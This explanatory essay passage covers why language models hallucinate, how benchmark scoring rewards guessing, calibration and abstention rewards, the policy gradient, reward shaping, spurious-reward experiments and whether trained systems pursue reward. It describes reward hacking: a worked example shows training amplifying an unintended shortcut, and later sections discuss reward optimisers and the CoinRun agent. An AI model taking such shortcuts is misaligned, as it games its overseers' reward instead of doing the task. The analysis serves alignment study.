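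With N training examples, the exact theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the error rate is at least the fraction of facts appearing once, minus 2/364 for birthdays, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. If the fraction is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20% in this case, so the bound could not be much higher.

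This would explain why models seldom get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times. But the theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training data, or a mismatch between training and use, to increase the error rate. Partial patterns among real facts, however, would make some of them easier to guess.

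Models also make errors about facts that aren't rare. They are known for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so if the two sentences are equally common, its error rate is at least one half however much data it has.

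Errors are not inevitable for all language models. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that a system with a calculator and a database of answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their theorem applies only to models that stay calibrated to the text, as models tend to do after pretraining. Later training can move a model away from the text's distribution.

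### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

The second half of the argument is that most tests developers use to score models after pretraining reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance.

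Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should score 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors should score 5 or 6, so even this test may favour guessing over abstaining.

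A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, answering raises the expected score only when p is above t.

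| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |

The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but this is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

Error penalties are an old idea, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. But when the question states the penalty, a single model can guess under one rule and abstain under another.

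### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave them to two OpenAI models, first without any scoring rule and then telling the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
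| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When no rule was stated, o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. In earlier results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini also had higher accuracy and more errors, with 24% accuracy and 75% errors against 22% and 26% for the newer model.

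If each error lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −56.2, based on the first two rows. This would reverse the ranking, but both models would still have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When no scoring rule was stated, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

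The method also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but there the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so this result doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy. Stating the penalty alone didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, the score they would get by always abstaining.

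These experiments show which methods a scoring rule favours, but they don't test whether benchmarks cause hallucinations, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different rules. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample to the idea that developers have to train models to guess. OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than its predecessor when no scoring rule was stated.

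### Adding confidence to the reward

More direct evidence comes from changing the reward during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the same rule that most benchmarks use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give its confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

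reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p). The model maximises this by reporting q = p, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

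The second property depends on the choice of scoring rule. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero gets a perfect score. Using the log loss instead causes a similar problem, even with the reward for correctness. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

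Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question normally requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They repeated the measurements on six other sets of questions.

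| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an error rate of 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tasks, and its measured calibration errors were the same. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The reward did not depend on confidence, so training did not push the model to report it accurately.

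The model trained with the new reward also had to write out an analysis of its uncertainty, which might have explained the improvement, so Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

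An average gap of 0.21 on other tasks is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The theorem concerns a perfect optimum on the training distribution, so it doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere. A calibrated model can also still hallucinate. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

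### Rewarding abstention

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, instead gave a reward for "I don't know". A correct answer got 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention a fixed amount r. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The percentages below are each model's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

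| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

The results broadly follow the incentives. Each question had four possible answers, so even a random guess would be right 25% of the time. At r = −0.5, neither model abstained. As r rose, both abstained more and made fewer errors, but also gave fewer correct answers.

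However, training did not always produce the strategy with the highest reward. At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question and averaged a reward of 0.30. Its behaviour in the row above would have averaged 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.324. The difference is small and could be due to chance, since the test set had only about 100 questions.

The training failed more clearly on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite almost never abstained on these problems, even when its instructions allowed it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and after training with r = −0.25 Granite never abstained, although its accuracy rose to 66%. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this version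 got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. It therefore solved 57% of the problems it attempted, compared with 46% before either kind of training and 66% after reinforcement learning alone, when it attempted every problem.

### Answering despite signs that a question has no answer

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their account. Real users rarely state how bad an error would be, so ordinary questions without a scoring rule are a more realistic test. Dividing replies into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers and how serious each error is. In the preprint, they add that some errors depend on context the model never sees, such as whether a question about phones meant mobiles or landlines.

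Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe hallucination as a failure of control instead of a lack of knowledge. They gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

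If one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, this difference was smaller for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average. The models therefore carried some information about which questions had no answer. Even so, the difference favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one model to 41% in another.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier that used these components' activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

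This finding limits what the theorem about pretraining can explain. The theorem applies to errors on facts that a model can't distinguish from falsehoods, but some of these models hallucinated even though they had usable evidence that they should abstain. The finding fits better with the argument about grading, and Nguyen and colleagues cite grading as a likely source of pressure to guess. But their experiments describe how finished models decide, not which part of training produced the imbalance. Unlike the questions in the birthday example, many of theirs were unanswerable because a passage lacked the necessary information, which a model can detect by reading the passage.

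### Traces of next-word prediction in exact tasks

The theorem about rare facts concerns information missing from the training data. Next-word prediction may also affect performance on tasks where the question contains everything needed for the answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where models would fail at such tasks. They expected higher accuracy when the task was common in Internet text, when the correct output was probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input was probable.

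A simple calculation shows why the probability of the output might matter. Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the evidence so far favours the right word over a wrong one by three to one. If the wrong word is ten times as common in text, a predictor that combines both facts will favour the wrong word by ten to three. Combining them is a sensible way to predict uncertain text, but it causes mistakes when the task has one exact answer.

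McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found strong support for their predictions. The figures below are for GPT-4.

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
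| Encoding a sentence in a cipher, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Individual errors followed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

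The effect of the output's probability is the more specific evidence for a link to next-word prediction. A model might do better on common ciphers because it has had more practice with them, as a person would. Practice explains the list-reversal result less naturally, because the instructions are the same in both cases and only the probability of the answer differs. The tests still don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, since every model studied had learned from similar text. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks because they were likely to produce errors, so the figures don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. They also analysed only next-word prediction, not the later training that both models had received.

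A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, whose developers had also trained it to reason. If next-word prediction partly caused the errors, training on a further objective should reduce them but might not remove them, because that training starts from the pretrained weights. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests, but its accuracy still varied with probability in the same ways. Its training probably included next-word prediction as well as reasoning, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model trained only to reason would have the same weaknesses.

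## How reinforcement learning turns reward into behaviour

Reinforcement learning, unlike next-word prediction, scores behaviour the system itself produces, so what the system learns depends on both the score and what it happened to try.

### States, actions and returns

A state is the situation a system is in, and an action is something it can do in that state. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment supplies a reward and a new state, until the episode ends. For a robot, the state might be its position and the action a movement. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

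The return adds up the rewards of an episode:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.387 to the return if γ is 0.9, and 0.914 if γ is 0.99. A reward of 0.5 on the first step is therefore worth more than a reward of 1 on the tenth if γ is 0.9, but less if γ is 0.99, so the discount is part of the objective.

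The objective is the expected return, J(θ) = E[R], where θ denotes the policy's parameters. The expectation is over the randomness in both the environment and the policy's choices. The distribution being averaged over therefore depends on θ, unlike in ordinary risk, where the distribution of examples stays the same whatever the model does.

### The policy gradient

Raising J by small steps requires knowing its slope with respect to θ. Let τ be a complete episode, with all its states and actions, let p(τ) be its probability under the current policy, and let R(τ) be its return. Then J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. Changing θ changes each episode's probability but not its return, so the slope of J is the sum of ∇p(τ) × R(τ), where ∇ means "the slope of".

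Nobody can add up every possible episode, but ∇p(τ) equals p(τ) × ∇ ln p(τ), which turns the sum into an average that training can estimate from samples:

∇J = E[ R(τ) × ∇ ln p(τ) ]

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows them. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. This gives the policy gradient:

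∇J = E[ R(τ) × ( ∇ ln π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ ln π(a₂|s₂) + … ) ]

The policy acts, and training then makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, actions followed by high returns become more likely at the expense of the others. The formula uses the value of the reward but not its slope, so a program that only outputs "right" or "wrong" can train a neural network this way, even though the same 0-1 score had no useful slope for gradient descent in classification.

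Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from every return makes the estimates of the slope less noisy. It leaves their average unchanged because the probabilities of all episodes always add up to one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, takes its baseline from several attempts at the same prompt. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*). If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so a mistaken step in a solution that reaches the right answer becomes more likely along with the rest.

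### A shortcut that training may or may not find

Suppose a system can complete a task honestly, for a reward of 0.6, or use a shortcut that the designers didn't intend, for a reward of 1. It takes the shortcut with probability p = 0.1. The expected return is

J = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p

As in the coin example, θ is the log-odds of p, and p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of J is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036.

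The sampled updates average to the same number. When the system takes the shortcut, the update is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. When it works honestly, the update is 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06, since making honest work more likely lowers the log-odds of the shortcut. The system takes the shortcut 10% of the time and works honestly 90% of the time, so the average update is 0.09 − 0.054 = 0.036. Because this is positive, the shortcut becomes more likely even though training rewards honest work nine times as often.

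The speed depends heavily on how often the system takes the shortcut at the start. The table uses exact slopes and steps of size 1.

| Initial probability of the shortcut | Slope | Steps until the probability reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.036 | about 34 |
| 1% | 0.004 | about 270 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | about 2,500 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

In the last row, the best policy is still to take the shortcut every time, but no update moves towards it. Two systems with the same reward can therefore behave in opposite ways. In practice, training estimates the slope from a limited number of attempts, so the result depends partly on luck. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that none uses the shortcut is 19% if each attempt has a 10% probability of using it, and 98% if that probability is 0.1%. Under GRPO, a group in which no attempt uses the shortcut produces no update, because every attempt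 has the same reward.

Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best. Engineers can encourage it by making the system's choices more random or by adding a bonus for unusual actions. Too little exploration can keep the system from discovering a harmful shortcut, but also from discovering good behaviour, as happened with the Granite model's abstentions in the previous section.

### Changes of reward that leave the best policy alone

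When rewards are rare, designers often add smaller ones along the way, a practice called reward shaping. This can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot in a corridor gets 1 for reaching a door, and a designer adds 0.1 for every step towards it. The robot can earn 0.1 every two steps by walking back and forth without ever reaching the door. With no discounting, a hundred steps of this earn 5, more than it could get by going straight to a nearby door.

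In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which extra rewards can be added without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards over an episode, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the policy cannot affect. In the corridor, a potential of −0.1 times the distance to the door adds 0.1 for a step towards it and subtracts 0.1 for a step away, so walking back and forth earns no extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition based on the state, the action and the next state makes the wrong policy best in some environment.

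Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the best policy. Adding the same amount to every step's reward has no effect on it either if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it can favour longer or shorter episodes. Squaring non-negative rewards preserves their order but can still change the best policy. For example, a certain reward of 0.6 beats an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5 on average. After squaring, the certain reward is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5.

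These results concern the best policy, but a safe addition can still change which policy training finds. Designers usually add one for that reason, since intermediate rewards let the policy gradient start improving the policy before the system has ever reached the door.

### Whether every goal can be a reward

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

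Some goals cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a car passes two junctions, can keep left or right at each, and has the goal of keeping to the same side at both, where either side is acceptable. Let the rewards be L₁ and R₁ at the first junction and L₂ and R₂ at the second. The two consistent policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, while the two inconsistent ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so if the consistent policies tie for best, the inconsistent ones must tie with them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist and gives efficient algorithms that construct a Markov reward for a given task or determine that there is none. A Markov reward can express the car's goal if the state includes the side it took at the first junction.

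Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what a goal must satisfy. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
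- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory and guarantee that a single number can represent how good each history is. The fifth makes it possible to split that number into a reward for each step, with the factor serving as the discount. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and discount exist exactly when all five hold. The discount can vary from step to step. The rewards are then fixed except for their overall scale.

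Ordinary goals can break these conditions. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared violates completeness. Someone who would accept no risk of a death, however small, to save £100 violates continuity, because no gamble between saving £100 and a death is as good as saving nothing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a reward can only encode goals whose parts can all be compared and traded against each other. Wald's suggested cap on the probability of a fatal error, described in the first section, also doesn't fit easily into a single average.

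Even when a suitable reward exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that designers will find it or that training on it will produce the best policy, so both have to be tested by experiment.

### An experiment in which behaviour followed the reward

In most large systems, nobody knows the best policy for a given reward, so it is hard to tell how closely the trained policy matches it. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) uses a task small enough to solve exactly. The system has to identify a hidden target, and it can consult several tools, each with a known reliability and cost, before answering. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks with the total cost of the tools used, and a wrong one earns nothing. The reliabilities, costs and budget change from episode to episode, so no fixed routine works.

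They compared trained policies with two known strategies. Bayes dynamic programming works backwards from the last possible tool call to find the best plan, while the knowledge gradient looks only one call ahead. Both use the evidence in the same way, but they can choose different actions. Suppose the target is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and each call gives the right answer 65% of the time. It takes two reports of B to make B more likely than A. A single call therefore can't change the best answer, so the knowledge gradient answers A without making one. A plan that makes a second call if the first reports B is right 74.1% of the time instead of 70%, which gives a higher expected reward even if each call reduces the reward by 1%.

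Wu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, using different rewards and without ever showing them the right actions. One group received a reward only for the final answer. Another received a score after each call for how much it had improved the evidence, relative to its cost. A third received step-by-step rewards based on potentials, which left the best policy unchanged. The table gives the share of 1,024 test situations in which each group's most likely action matched each strategy. They chose these situations because the strategies clearly disagreed there.

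| Reward in training | Matches the planner | Matches the one-step strategy | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Steps based on potentials | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |

These figures are averages over five training runs, which differed by only about two percentage points. Where one action was clearly best under a policy's own reward, the policy trained on the final answer chose it 96.9% of the time and the one trained on immediate progress chose it 95.7% of the time. Both policies therefore came close to the behaviour their reward favoured. Across 256 tasks, the planner's average return was 0.770 and the one-step strategy's was 0.716, so rewarding immediate progress, though it looked sensible, favoured a strategy that was worse for the task as a whole.

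Wu and colleagues also varied how much later progress counted towards the reward for an earlier call. As this weight rose from 0 to 1, the policies changed from mostly matching the one-step strategy to mostly matching the planner. The change came between 0.5 and 0.7, where the reward also began to favour the planner's action in most test situations. The policies made different decisions from similar estimates. A simple decoder could recover the probability of each target from the networks' internal activity about equally well in both groups. But when the researchers raised the number of remaining calls from two to four, the policy trained on the final answer changed its choices about nine times as much as the one trained on immediate progress.

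The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on plain-English descriptions of the task, and it persisted when they reworded the descriptions. This is strong evidence that reward can determine strategy, because they changed the reward and knew the best policy for each version. The conditions were favourable, though, because exploration is easy with a few tools and short episodes, and even the language model received exact reliabilities and a fixed list of actions. Matching a strategy's choices also doesn't show that a network carries out the same calculation internally.

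### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found large gains from rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
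|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The gain in the fourth row is the most puzzling. If every answer has an even chance of earning a reward of 1, the expected return is 0.5 whatever the policy does, so the slope of the objective is zero. The gain must therefore come from the update rule, the model or the test rather than from the objective.

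The effect of random rewards also depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with questions newer than any of the models, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others, which changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Skills the model already had

Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from prose to code.

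They then induced the habit directly by making the Qwen model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. So a good part of the gain could come from getting the Qwen model to use a method it had already learned, and a model without that method had no similar ability to bring out.

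This explains what changed, but not why random rewards would favour code over prose. The 2025 version of the paper proposed that a bias in GRPO was the cause, and the February 2026 revision makes this its main explanation. GRPO reuses each batch of attempts for several updates, and a limit called clipping restricts how far they can move the policy. With a limit of 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%. Both tokens can reach their lower limits. Random increases and decreases therefore cancel less completely for the more probable token, which tends to gain. By this account, clipping strengthens whatever the model already does most.

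When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping in three different ways, they did not see the same gain within 650 steps. Other runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, apparently by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found further support in a simple choice problem with no language model, where GRPO favoured options that were already likely and the plain policy gradient did not. In their tests of language models with random rewards, performance stayed flat under two other algorithms, while GRPO could raise or lower it considerably.

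Chen and colleagues disagree, because they calculated an upper bound on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too small to act as a useful learning signal. In their experiments, clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but this did not by itself improve accuracy. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is already mostly right, because it produces few wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance. That could explain why strong models do better than weak ones under random rewards, but not why they improve.

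### Memorised test questions

The gain may also be due more to the choice of test than to better reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published later, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The MATH-500 problems had very probably been in its pretraining data, so random rewards might have helped it recall answers.

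To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged performance. They also found that the official chat format lowered the Qwen model's starting score, so part of the apparent gain came from recovering from a poor choice of prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples to a prompt requires no training.

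*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But the paper counts a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation if random rewards also help on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such cases with OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have released copies saved at many points in training. They compared a copy from the end of pretraining with one trained further on 5 billion tokens from a more selective, task-focused collection. They trained both on the same written attempts with the same random rewards, then tested them on generated arithmetic problems.

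| Source of the attempts | Copy trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain, points | Highest final accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Since both copies saw the same attempts and rewards, the quality of the attempts cannot explain why the later copy gained more. This counts against Chen and colleagues' account as a full explanation. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later copy had abilities it wasn't yet using, which even uninformative training could bring out.

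The average gains are much smaller than the gains in the best runs. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score also brings back the information about correctness that the random reward left out. Drift alone could also produce some average gain. Suppose accuracy depended on a single log-odds, starting at 13.5%, and random updates raised it by 2 in half of the runs and lowered it by 2 in the other half. Accuracy would be 54% in the runs that rose and 2% in the runs that fell, an average of 28%, because there is more room to rise than to fall. This would fit the unstable results that Wu, Zhang and colleagues saw on their own arithmetic problems.

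Drift doesn't explain everything. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Even without a problem to solve, the instruction seems to have made the model produce mathematical reasoning, which random updates could then strengthen.

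The choice of starting model also matters when the reward is correct. Two OLMo copies that each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems went through the same training with rewards for right answers. The best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best from the other reached 55%.

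## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

The tool-using transformers in the previous section followed different strategies after training on different rewards. Saying that such systems want reward can mean three separate things: that training strengthened behaviour that scored well (selection), that the trained system holds information about its reward or about whatever calculates it (representation), or that the system chooses actions because they score well (pursuit).

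Training can select a behaviour for its reward without the trained system representing or pursuing that reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%. The policy is a single number, the log-odds of pulling the left lever, and policy-gradient training has raised it until the policy pulls left 99% of the time. The policy has no input about payouts and no memory to store them in, so it can't represent them or act on them. If someone swaps the payout rates after training ends, the policy keeps pulling left. If training continues after the swap, with exact gradients and a step size of 1, it takes about 180 updates before the policy pulls the right lever half the time.

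A system can also represent its reward without pursuing it. A language model trained on text about automated grading may be able to describe a grader accurately and still do what the user asked, even when the grader would reward something else.

### Reward as a cause of habits

In a standard policy gradient method, the reward is a score that only determines how training changes the policy's weights. The policy never receives it, although the word "reward" suggests something received and enjoyed. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from this that selecting a system for high reward gives little reason to expect it to pursue reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

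Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Thoughts about the button didn't contribute to the action, so the press doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no existing tendency to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because it could predict that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear up rubbish.

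Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not produce systems that seek reward, because it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in a room, training favours "reach the red object" as much as "get reward". Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people care about many other things. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is another example.

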